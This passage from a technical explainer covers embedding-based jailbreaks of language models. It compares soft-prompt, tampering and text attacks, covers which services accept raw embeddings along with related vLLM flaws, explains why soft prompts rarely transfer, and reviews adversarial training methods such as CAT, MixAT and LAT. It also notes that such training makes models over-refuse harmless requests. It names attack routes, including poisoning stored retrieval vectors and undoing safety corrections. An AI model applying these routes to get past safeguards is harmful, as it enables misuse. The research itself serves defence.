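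The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. Its result is a safe but loose upper limit on how well known text attacks work. For representation rerouting, tampering reached 0.66 and text attacks only 0.28, so someone who released that model only as a chat service would greatly overestimate the known risk if they relied on the tampering result. As with steering, an intervention that works inside the model may have no known equivalent in text.

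Across the 65 models, the embedding attack tended to do better where text attacks did better. This evidence is weaker than it would be from 65 separately trained models, because eight versions from one training run are not independent. Early versions have also had little knowledge removed, so no attack can restore much, which alone makes the results of different attacks rise and fall together. Che and colleagues reduced this effect by giving more weight to the versions that had unlearned most successfully.

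The correlations were weaker in a harder test, which used a text attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the researchers. Pruning (deleting the least important weights) and fine-tuning on unrelated text still clearly predicted the attack's success, but the paper doesn't list the embedding attack among the successful predictors. The researchers also ran a separate experiment on nine other models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. They found no clear correlation between tampering results and the success of the five text attacks, though tampering results did correlate with the success of an automated attack that works over several turns of conversation.

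Tampering results were most useful in combination with text attacks. When four attacks were used to predict how well the strongest text attack would do, including tampering among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. The combination of three attacks with the smallest error was two text attacks and the embedding attack. Tampering did not consistently improve predictions for the average text attack, probably because text attacks are so similar to each other.

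### When the attack fails

An unrestricted attack on a single known answer almost never fails, so it isn't a useful test of a model. Failure is informative when the attack uses one soft prompt shared across questions, is tested on questions it wasn't trained on, and succeeds on the original model, before unlearning or safety training. If it fails on the original model too, the attack may simply be bad.

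A failed attack is evidence that a model lacks knowledge only if the model still works. TAR resisted tampering best in the comparison by Che and colleagues, with an accuracy of 0.36 after the strongest attack. But its score for fluent, helpful answers had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12. A model that can barely write will fail biology questions whatever it knows, and no attack on its input would change that.

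Even a strong and well-controlled embedding attack can miss information still in the weights. In the same study, a single step of fine-tuning on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The excerpts are unlikely to have contained the answers, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights. To find out whether knowledge is gone, a developer therefore has to try changing the weights as well as the input.

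A failed embedding attack is evidence, but not proof, that text prompts would fail too. Gradient descent may have missed a soft prompt that works, and a text prompt can be much longer than the soft prompts that the auditor tried. An auditor can check the result by running text attacks on the same model. If a text prompt of the same length succeeds, the embeddings of its tokens are a soft prompt that the search should have found, provided that they lie within the search's limits. The failed embedding attack is then better evidence of a weak search than of a robust model.

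## Who can feed a model embeddings instead of text?

An auditor who runs an embedding attack usually has the model's weights and can feed any vector into its first layer. Most people use language models through a company's service, which determines what they can send.

| Form of access | Vectors outside the vocabulary? | Who or what chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only service | No | – |
| Service that accepts images or audio | Yes | An encoder, from what the user sends |
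| Retrieval system that inserts text | No | – |
| Retrieval system that inserts vectors | Yes | Whoever can write to the stored vectors |
| Server that accepts prompt embeddings | Yes | The user |
| Downloaded weights | Yes | The user |

### Text and retrieved documents

Users of a text-only service can send only hard prompts, and only those that the tokenizer produces from text. A tokenizer normally splits a given text in one way, so if it treats "hello" as one token, a user can't send the word as "hel" followed by "lo".

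Researchers at first paid little attention to embedding attacks, partly because the interfaces of closed models usually require natural language. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023), most work focused on attacks that would transfer to those models.

Many services also search a collection of documents before they answer. The search often compares embeddings, but these come from a separate model and only help to choose passages. The language model receives the passages as text, so its input still contains only tokens from its vocabulary.

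Some systems give the language model vectors instead of text. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* mentions a retrieval pipeline as one possible source of these vectors. The risk in such a pipeline depends on who can change the stored vectors. Someone with that access could insert a soft prompt, and the model would receive it whenever another user's question retrieved that entry. People who can only add documents can't set the vectors directly, because the system computes them from the text.

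### Images and audio

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes a common design in which a projection module maps the image encoder's vectors into the language model's embedding space. The resulting "pseudo-tokens" go before the text embeddings and need not match any row of E. A user who uploads a picture therefore supplies a kind of soft prompt but cannot choose its vectors directly.

Images give more freedom than hard prompts, which are isolated points in the embedding space, but less than unrestricted soft prompts, which can be any point in it. Suppose an encoder takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and produces 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. The image has 150,528 numbers and the vectors have 1,048,576 in total. Even if colours could vary continuously, the encoder's outputs would form a surface of at most 150,528 dimensions in a space with about seven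 times as many.

Colour values are not quite continuous. Each usually has only 256 levels, so an image of this size can hold at most 1.2 million bits, about as many as 71,000 real tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. But the levels are close enough together for gradient descent to work well. Rounding an optimised colour value moves it by at most half a level, whereas rounding a free vector to a token can move it a long way. This helps to explain why Carlini and colleagues' image attacks succeeded every time, while text attacks on a closely related model mostly failed.

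The same argument applies to sound. One second of audio with 16,000 samples of 16 bits each can hold 256,000 bits. Some models, however, convert images or sound into tokens from a fixed list, so these inputs are hard prompts.

Unlike soft prompts, images may not be able to reproduce every hard prompt, because there may be no image that the encoder turns into the embeddings of a given text. An image attack can therefore fail where a text attack would succeed.

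Optimising an image by gradient descent requires white-box access to the encoder and the language model. Users of a closed service can submit images, which are a nearly continuous input, but they can't get gradients. They can try many images and compare the replies, or optimise an image on another model and hope that it also works on the closed one.

### Servers that accept vectors

vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models on a server. Its documentation page, vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, notes that a model "is not limited to processing only the embeddings corresponding to its token vocabulary". If the operator turns the feature on, users can send a matrix with one row per position and d columns. An earlier version of vLLM's page mentions this only for plain text completion. The current one also covers chat, where vectors can appear in any message, before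 or after ordinary text.

The page warns operators to enable the feature only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server. Several security advisories show that this was a real problem:

- In November 2025, NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, reported that vLLM did not properly check the vectors it received. Malicious data could corrupt the server's memory, crash it and possibly let the sender run code on it.
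- The first fix switched the feature off by default. According to OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, this left the cause in place, and servers with the feature on could still crash. Version 0.13.0 added the missing checks, and NVD (2026) later gave the remaining fault its own entry.
- In July 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) described another crash. Anyone with permission to send completion requests could shut down a server running certain models by sending a prompt made only of vectors. Version 0.24.0 fixed this.

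These faults affect the server, not the model's replies, and fixing them doesn't prevent embedding attacks. A soft prompt is a well-formed list of ordinary numbers, so it passes a check for malformed data. A server could reject every vector that doesn't match a row of E, but then it might as well accept only text. Embedding attacks are therefore another good reason to limit the feature to trusted users, though the warning that gives this advice doesn't mention them.

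vLLM has also accepted precomputed image embeddings since version 0.5.5, according to another OSV entry. Users who can send these bypass the image encoder, so they are not limited to the vectors it can produce.

Prompt embeddings matter most when a company hosts an open model. A user could download the same model, optimise a soft prompt on their own copy, and send that prompt to the company's server. A filter on incoming text would have nothing to check, although a filter on the replies would still work.

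Besides images and retrieval, vendors cite privacy as a reason to turn the feature on. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, a guide to its Dynamo software, recommends the feature as a "secure alternative" to text, because sensitive data becomes embeddings before it reaches the server. This protects ordinary text very little, because its embeddings are rows of E, and anyone with a copy of E, including the server's operator, can look up the matching tokens.

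Operators can use prompt embeddings without letting users supply their own. In a set-up that NVIDIA describes for its NIM software, a separate program receives text, converts it into embeddings and forwards them to the model. If users can't reach the model's server directly, they can still send only text.

### What embedding access adds to open weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can set its input vectors without permission. Schwinn and colleagues argued in 2023 that this deserved more attention, since someone who wants to spread misinformation or get instructions for malicious software can use an open model. Their attack made Llama-2-7B-chat begin with an affirmative reply to every request in a standard set of harmful ones. It took an average of 8.8 passes through the model, which they reported was several orders of magnitude faster than the text attacks of the time.

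The comparison with text searches exaggerates how much embedding access adds, because someone who runs the model can also, without any optimisation, write the affirmative opening into the reply and let the model continue. The model also didn't always continue usefully after the embedding attack, and sometimes kept repeating the same phrase.

The holder of the weights can also retrain the model or steer its activations, but a soft prompt has some practical advantages over retraining. In Schwinn and colleagues' later experiments, it reached the same success rate in fewer steps, and optimising a few thousand numbers takes less memory than adjusting billions. A single vector for Llama-3.1-8B takes up 8 kilobytes, while a retrained copy of the model takes up about 16 gigabytes, although a LoRA correction is much smaller. A soft prompt also leaves the weights unchanged, so the same running model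 can answer one request normally and the next under attack, and comparing the weights with the published file would reveal nothing wrong.

Activation steering shares most of these advantages, and retraining can do things that soft prompts can't. Fine-tuning also recovered knowledge from several unlearned models after a single step on harmless text. For someone who already has the weights, embedding access therefore mostly saves time and money, which may matter to a person with little hardware or an auditor with hundreds of models to test. But it would make little sense to withhold a model because of embedding attacks alone, since releasing it also allows fine-tuning.

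What an open model can do after someone removes its safeguards matters more than how they remove them. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Estimates of the lag in cyber capabilities are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI had previously measured six to ten months. A lag of a few months can still mean a big difference in capability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable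 than the strongest closed U.S. models" in cyber.

By these estimates, an embedding attack on the best open model can elicit roughly the capabilities the best closed models had several months earlier. Someone who wants greater capabilities has to attack a closed model.

### Why text attacks carry over and soft prompts mostly don't

An attack transfers if it was optimised on one model and also works on another. Text attacks often transfer, sometimes from small open models to large closed ones. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that attacks on the data can transfer, but attacks on a model's internal representation of the data generally don't unless the two models' representations are aligned.

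Their explanation starts with two networks that behave identically. Suppose the first represents each input as a pair of numbers, (a, b), and outputs the first number. The second represents it as (b, a) and outputs the second number. Both output a for every input, so any change to the input affects their outputs equally. But adding (1, 0) to the representation raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged.

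In general, suppose the first network computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H numbers representing the input x, and w is a list of weights. For an invertible matrix Q, the second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output. Adding the same vector δ to both representations changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ).

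If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most effective attack of its size on the first network, the ratio of the second change to the first averages zero. Half the time, the attack pushes the second network's output in the wrong direction. The typical size of the ratio is

√(2 / (πH)),

which is about 0.012 when H is 4,096. So only about 1 per cent of the effect carries over, and the probability that even 10 per cent does is below 3 in a billion. Real networks are not exact rotations of each other, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so these figures don't predict transfer rates for real models.

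The researchers tested the idea on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Each was trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, to about 95 per cent accuracy. For each attack, the researchers looked for one change that would make the networks mistake 20 images of one class for another particular class.

Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers not used in the optimisation. Changes to the activations at one of several layers inside the network were far less successful on other classifiers than on the original. Larger changes strengthened the attack on the original classifier but didn't help it transfer, and neither did optimising on up to seven classifiers at once. Changes at the first layer tested occasionally transferred, perhaps because the classifiers' representations had not yet diverged much.

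A text prompt can be reused on another model because each model looks up its own embeddings for the tokens. A soft prompt skips that lookup, so the second model receives vectors that were optimised for the first. Gupta and colleagues tested whether soft prompts still work on other models, using eight versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They grouped the models by vector size (2,048, 4,096 or 5,120 numbers), since a model can only take vectors of its own size. On each model, they optimised a soft prompt of 80 free vectors to make it comply with harmful requests. They repeated this five times and tried the results on the other models in the group. A judge model gave the replies to new requests a score from 1 to 5. The soft prompts were "overwhelmingly ineffective" on the other models and mostly didn't raise the score.

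This evidence has two weaknesses. The optimisation was unstable, so the soft prompts varied widely in how well they worked even on the model that produced them, and those that worked poorly there can't be expected to work well on other models. Gupta and colleagues also ran no text attack on the same eight models. For comparison, they cite a success rate of around 24 per cent for the text attack by Zou and colleagues on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2, but that figure comes from a different experiment on different models.

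### When soft prompts do transfer

A further experiment supports the explanation more directly by creating models with similar representations. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights on three datasets, saving a copy every 200 steps up to 800, which gave 13 related models including the original. Soft prompts transferred consistently among them, and many worked as well on another model as on the one used to produce them.

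The researchers then gave pairs of models the same 100 web texts and compared their activations. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 for the related models and below 0.05 for independently developed ones, whose activations were nearly perpendicular.

Another measure, centred kernel alignment, compares which texts each model represents as similar, and rotating a model's representations doesn't change it. It reached 0.99 out of 1 even for some of the independent pairs. Two models can therefore organise texts in nearly the same way while using different directions, as in the example of the swapped numbers. Gupta and colleagues suggest that soft prompts may transfer more easily if larger models come to represent the world in the same way. But a vector copied from one model to another would still fail if the models came to organise texts more alike while still using different directions.

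Image attacks behave more like soft prompts than like text. Two earlier studies found that images optimised to get around safety training didn't transfer between models that accept pictures, even when the images were optimised on eight models at once. Gupta and colleagues took 16 models from the same family and optimised a short text on two of them at a time. A single text's success on the other 14 ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, with some sign of better transfer to models built on the same language model.

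The step that converts pictures into embeddings seems to stop image attacks from transferring between models. When Gupta and colleagues optimised the vectors this step produces instead of the picture, the attack did transfer. They conclude that the language models were similar enough for the attack to transfer, but the projection modules turned the same picture into very different vectors. Users of an image-only service can't skip that step.

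### From an open model to a closed one

A soft prompt that works on an open model is of little use against a closed one. A text-only service doesn't accept vectors, and rounding them to tokens usually destroys their effect. Even if the service accepted vectors, the closed model might require a different number of dimensions, and if the dimensions matched, the soft prompt would probably still do nothing useful.

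A company might fine-tune an open model and keep the new weights secret. If its server accepts prompt embeddings, an attacker could still optimise a soft prompt on the public original, and it would have a good chance of working on the private version. Gupta and colleagues tested this only on one small model with up to 800 steps of fine-tuning, and longer training might make the two versions differ too much for the attack to work.

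For other closed models, an attacker would do better to use the open model to search for hard prompts, which at least have a chance of transferring. Images may sometimes transfer too. Gupta and colleagues list several studies in which they did, but those attacks used pictures with meaningful content, aimed for toxic output in general, or targeted a single request. It is still unclear which of these differences made the images transfer.

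## Does training against embedding attacks protect against text prompts?

Someone who can only send a model text can't give it a soft prompt. Researchers still use embedding attacks to train models for text-only use, because these attacks take far less compute than searches over tokens. They hope that a model that learns to refuse under an embedding attack will also refuse under a text attack.

### Training against the worst case

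Adversarial training attacks a model while it is still learning. For each harmful request in the training data, an attack looks for the change to the input that does most to produce a harmful reply. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway. Researchers call this a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over requests x, of [max over δ in T(x) of loss(θ, x + δ)].

Here θ stands for the weights, δ for the change to the input, and T(x) for the set of changes the attack may make.

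The inner maximum is the expensive part. If the attack may add any m real tokens to the request, T(x) has V^m members. R2D2, a method that Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, searches these suffixes with GCG throughout training. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced this search with gradient steps on the embeddings. Their attack can move the embedding at each position i by its own vector δᵢ, as long as

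‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

The attack takes ten gradient steps to search within ε of each embedding for points that make a harmful reply as likely as possible. Training then makes that reply less likely and a refusal more likely. Researchers had already trained older models such as BERT on perturbed embeddings, mainly to improve their accuracy on ordinary text. Xhonneux and colleagues used the idea to make chat models resist attacks.

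### Which texts lie inside the ball

Suppose the training worked perfectly, so that the model refused a harmful request under every perturbation in the ball. If an attacker replaced its tokens v₁ to vₙ with v′₁ to v′ₙ, the guarantee would cover the new text only if

‖E(v′ᵢ) − E(vᵢ)‖ ≤ ε at every position i,

where E(v) is the embedding of token v.

The four tokens in the rounding example are at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With ε = 0.3, the guarantee covers infinitely many soft prompts but only one text, the original request, because the closest tokens are 1 apart. With ε = 1, it also covers texts that swap a token for one at an adjacent corner of the square, but not for the one at the opposite corner, which is 1.41 away. With ε = 1.42, every ball contains all four tokens, so the model has to refuse every text of that length, including the harmless ones.

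A developer therefore can't just make ε large. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" may differ by a single token. For a model to answer the first question and refuse every input within ε of the second, ε must be smaller than the distance between those two tokens' embeddings.

Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings, between 0.05 and 0.3 for their main method. They don't report how far apart the embeddings are, but two embeddings of average length lie within 0.05 times that length of each other only if the angle between them is under 3 degrees, a cosine similarity of at least 0.9987. At 0.3, the angle can be up to 17 degrees. Two embeddings at right angles would be 1.41 lengths apart, or 28 times the smaller ε. Perturbations within ε therefore probably include very few swaps of one word for another.

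Adding a suffix to a request puts it outside the ball for any ε, because the ball around a ten-token request contains only sequences of ten vectors, and a request with 20 extra tokens has 30. A rewritten request usually lies outside the ball too, since its length and most of its tokens change. Real training doesn't guarantee protection even inside the ball, because ten gradient steps can miss the worst point. If this training protects against suffixes and rewritten requests, the model must have generalised beyond the perturbations it was trained on, and only experiments can show whether it has.

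### What the first experiments found

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open models with 2 to 7 billion weights, using LoRA corrections. Their main method, CAT, mixes the attacked requests with ordinary conversations so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations because it limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour. Its loss is

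(h − 1/(2β))²,

where h measures how much more the model under attack favours refusing over complying than the original model did without an attack. With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, when the odds of refusing have risen by a factor of e², or about 7. Pushing the model further towards refusal raises the loss again.

R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model to find one attack, compared with 20 for CAT and CAPO. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needs 165.6 million passes, CAPO 553,000 and CAT 234,000. The paper's headline 299-fold reduction is for CAPO, and the reduction for CAT is about 708-fold. Part of the reduction comes from shorter training on smaller batches, so the 128-fold difference per attack is the fairer comparison of the two kinds of search.

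The researchers then tested the models on 40 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. AutoDAN evolves attack prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has another language model keep rewriting the request until the target complies. MT-Bench grades answers to ordinary questions out of ten. The table shows attack success rates and MT-Bench scores before and after training.

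| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 8.1 → 7.4 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 8.1 → 7.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 6.7 → 5.8 |
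| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 7.3 → 5.5 |
| Llama 2, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 6.3 → 6.0 |

GCG adds a suffix, so all its attacks lie outside the balls used in training, yet its success rate fell sharply on every model. The results for PAIR were much less consistent. CAT almost eliminated PAIR's success on Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, but barely reduced it on Mistral-7B and made no difference on Phi-3-mini.

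The gain against GCG comes from the perturbations. When the researchers trained Gemma and Phi-3-mini with the CAPO loss but without any attack, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 percentage points. Training with one large gradient step instead of ten still reduced the success rate on Gemma from 70 to 7.5 per cent. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks, which take less compute, could replace GCG in testing. But the p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation is based on only four models, all versions of Gemma.

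The training also made the models less useful, which benchmark scores don't always show. MMLU scores fell by less than 4 points, but standard MMLU tests leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks text as a conversation with a user, and a model may refuse far more often when the template is present. With the template, Zephyr-7B refused none of 5,700 MMLU questions before this training and 217 after it. Phi-3-mini with CAT answered 65 per cent of 40 simple harmless requests, down from 97.5 per cent.

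### Adding rewritten requests

*MIXAT* (2025) tested CAT against more attacks. On Llama3-8B, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 47.5 to 7.5 per cent, but PAIR still succeeded on 70 per cent of requests, and at least one of the attacks tested succeeded on 82.5 per cent.

The paper's own method, MixAT, moves the ball. It rewrites a harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text. If R(x) is the set of rewritten versions of x, the attack can use any

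x′ + δ, with x′ in R(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

By default, MixAT starts half its training batches from rewritten requests and half from the originals. The researchers compared this with training on rewritten requests alone, and with DualAT, which uses rewriting and perturbation in separate batches. Another variant of MixAT adds some GCG suffixes. The table gives percentages for Llama3-8B, except in one column, which is for Zephyr-7B. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of 250 requests designed to test whether models refuse too much.

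| Training | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered | Any attack, Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Perturbations only (CAT) | 70.0 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 48.4 | 67.5 |
| Rewritten requests only | 22.5 | 52.5 | 70.0 | 84.4 | 77.5 |
| DualAT | 25.0 | 20.0 | 37.5 | 32.8 | 22.5 |
| MixAT | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 15.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 7.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 47.6 | 7.5 |

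Training on embedding perturbations protected Llama3-8B against suffixes but not against PAIR, while training on rewritten requests protected it against PAIR but not against suffixes. MixAT did better than DualAT on both models, so perturbing the rewritten text seems to help more than alternating between the two kinds of attack. The abstract gives an attack success rate below 20 per cent for MixAT, but Llama3-8B doesn't reach that without the GCG suffixes.

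MixAT cost about $11 to run on Zephyr-7B, and adding GCG suffixes to only a tenth of the training mix raised this to $80. The attacks also have to be generated against the current model as it trains. Generating them all in advance on the original Llama3-8B raised the rate at which at least one attack succeeded from 25 to 52.5 per cent.

These figures come from 40 requests, so each request changes a figure by 2.5 percentage points and small differences mean little. The harm to users is clearer, since Llama3-8B answered only 40 per cent of the harmless requests in XSTest after MixAT training.

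### Perturbing later layers

Token embeddings are a network's first internal states, and the same kind of training can also perturb later ones. In latent adversarial training (LAT), the attack adds a bounded vector to the model's activations while it processes the request, and the model learns to behave well despite the perturbation. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) compared LAT with training on perturbed embeddings. In this early version of LAT, the attack only pushes the model away from good replies.

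Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed the attack at a particular harmful reply instead. They perturbed four layers spread through the network, each with its own limit. They expected this to remove whatever produces the unwanted behaviour more effectively, because activations in later layers represent more abstract features than embeddings do. LAT and CAT can overlap. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for example, used a version of LAT that perturbs the embeddings as well as layers 8, 16 and 24.

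Sheshadri and colleagues found that ordinary refusal training on Llama3-8B reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7 to 3.9 per cent. Adding perturbations to both the embeddings and the later layers during training reduced it to 0.9 per cent. PAIR's success rate rose from 8.9 to 14.3 per cent with refusal training alone, but fell to 3.3 per cent with the perturbations. They didn't test embedding perturbations alone on this model, so it is unclear how much perturbing the later layers contributed.

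Results elsewhere have been uneven. *MIXAT* reports that at least one attack succeeded on 40 per cent of requests to the published LAT version of Llama3-8B. When the researchers retrained the model with the public code, the figure was 67.5 per cent. On Zephyr-7B, at least one attack succeeded on 97.5 per cent of requests with one version of LAT and 52.5 per cent with another, but the second version's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 81.0 to 31.7 per cent.

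### Stronger attacks

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) later tested an attack they call inpainting, which gets past nearly all of these defences. They gave a harmful reply to a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, and had it write prompts that might naturally come before such a reply. The table gives success rates on 100 harmful requests to Llama3-8B. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a request, and the last column also counts PAIR and direct requests.

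| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Generated prompts and perturbations (DAT) | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

DAT, the researchers' own method, perturbs the embeddings of prompts written by the diffusion model. Its advantage against inpainting is partly due to training on prompts produced by the same technique. CAT's weakness is harder to dispute, because 88 per cent of the requests had a fluent text version that worked against it, although GCG almost always failed.

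*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the attack but gives more weight in training to the requests on which it works best. A request with loss ℓ gets a weight proportional to e^(ℓ/c), where c controls how strongly the method favours hard cases. With c = 1, two requests with losses of 2 and 0 get 88 and 12 per cent of the weight, whereas ordinary averaging would give them half each. Combined with CAPO, this weighting cut the average success rate of four attacks on Mistral-7B from 44.1 to 20.6 per cent. One version of CAT with the weighting brought the average to zero on Llama3-8B, but that model answered only 65 per cent of simple harmless requests. The four attacks included neither PAIR nor inpainting, so these results don't show that the weighting fixes CAT's main weakness.

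### Why does it help against text at all?

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation. They study a simplified transformer that sees N worked examples of a numerical task and predicts the answer to a new question. During training, an attack moves each example's embedding by up to ε. Afterwards, a different attack changes the last M examples themselves by up to ρ each. They prove that the error under this second attack is at most of the order of

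(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

plus a constant. The σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε in training reduces the bound, which Fu and Wang take as an explanation of why CAT works against text.

The proof doesn't cover jumps between tokens, which are the difficult part of the problem. Its inputs are vectors that can change by any small amount, and changing one by ρ moves its embedding by at most ρ times the largest singular value, so the second attack stays inside a ball around the original embeddings. The attack also alters existing examples, whereas a real suffix adds tokens. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Fu and others that training on suffixes of one length protects against suffixes quadratically longer. That result helps with length, but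 its theory also relies on small changes to examples rather than jumps between tokens.

If ε is very large and the embedding matrix is fixed, the formula gives a trained model that predicts zero for every question. No attack can change that prediction, but the model is useless. A chat model that refuses every request is robust in the same way.

Fu and Wang also tried penalising uneven singular values during training, as the bound suggests. They measured usefulness as the share of replies that a judge model preferred to those of an older OpenAI model. For Vicuna, ordinary CAT reduced this share from 77 to 37 per cent. Adding the penalty raised it to 65 per cent, though attacks succeeded somewhat more often. But the version with the penalty also gave the attacked requests only a fifth of the weight in the loss, which could explain much of the recovery. Changing the strength of the penalty made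 little difference, so the experiment only weakly supports the theory.

A more direct explanation is that embedding attacks and GCG affect the network in the same way. Both optimise the input to make a chosen harmful reply likely, and both may succeed by weakening an internal refusal signal. A model that learns to keep refusing under one kind of attack might then resist the other. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) relies on this idea. It perturbs the activation dimensions most closely tied to refusal and trains the model to refuse anyway. A shared mechanism would explain why CAT protects against suffixes that lie outside its balls. It would also fit CAT's failures against fluent rewritten requests if some of these never trigger the refusal signal, but none of the experiments here tests that directly.

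Hu and colleagues attribute the failures to the choice of training requests. They argue that perturbations cover unusual inputs close to each request, but a small set of requests leaves out most of the natural ways to ask for the same thing. Their results support this, since raising the number of generated prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced inpainting's success rate from 54 to 22 per cent. Sixteen poor prompts, which rarely produced the harmful reply even from an undefended model, helped less than one good prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with style. Their models could refuse a request that began "Tell me" but accept a polite version of it.

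In their versions of CAT and DAT, Hu and colleagues also set ε to infinity and limited the attack only by its number of steps. CAT still reduced GCG's success rate to 4 per cent. A carefully chosen radius is therefore not essential, and what the model learns may depend more on where a few gradient steps lead than on the exact radius.

Some of the gain probably comes from the trained models refusing more requests of every kind, but that can't be the main explanation. In the tests by *MIXAT*, Llama3-8B trained with CAT answered fewer than half of the harmless requests in XSTest, yet PAIR still succeeded on 70 per cent of harmful requests.

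### Resisting text is not resisting embeddings

Hard prompts are also soft prompts, so robustness to embeddings implies robustness to text of the same length, but not the reverse. The models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained with CAT and CAPO show this. They resisted the embedding attack better than the original models when δ was limited, but the attack succeeded against all of them when the limit was removed. LAT has the same limitation, since steering still mostly succeeded against the LAT model that completely resisted a text attack.

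A text-only service only needs to be robust to text attacks, so it doesn't matter that an unrestricted embedding attack would succeed. The developer can train the model against embedding attacks, which takes little compute, but has to test it with text attacks, including fluent rewritten requests, and check how many harmless requests it still answers. The results for PAIR and inpainting show that a low success rate for GCG is not enough to establish robustness to text.

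An open-weight release, or a server that accepts prompt embeddings from the public, would need robustness to embeddings of any size, because users can choose their own ε. None of the methods described here provides that robustness. People who have the weights may not need an attack. *MIXAT* multiplied its LoRA corrections by a factor between 0 and 1.5, and attacks succeeded more often as the factor fell. If a developer releases such a correction as a separate file, a user can set the factor to zero and get the original model back.
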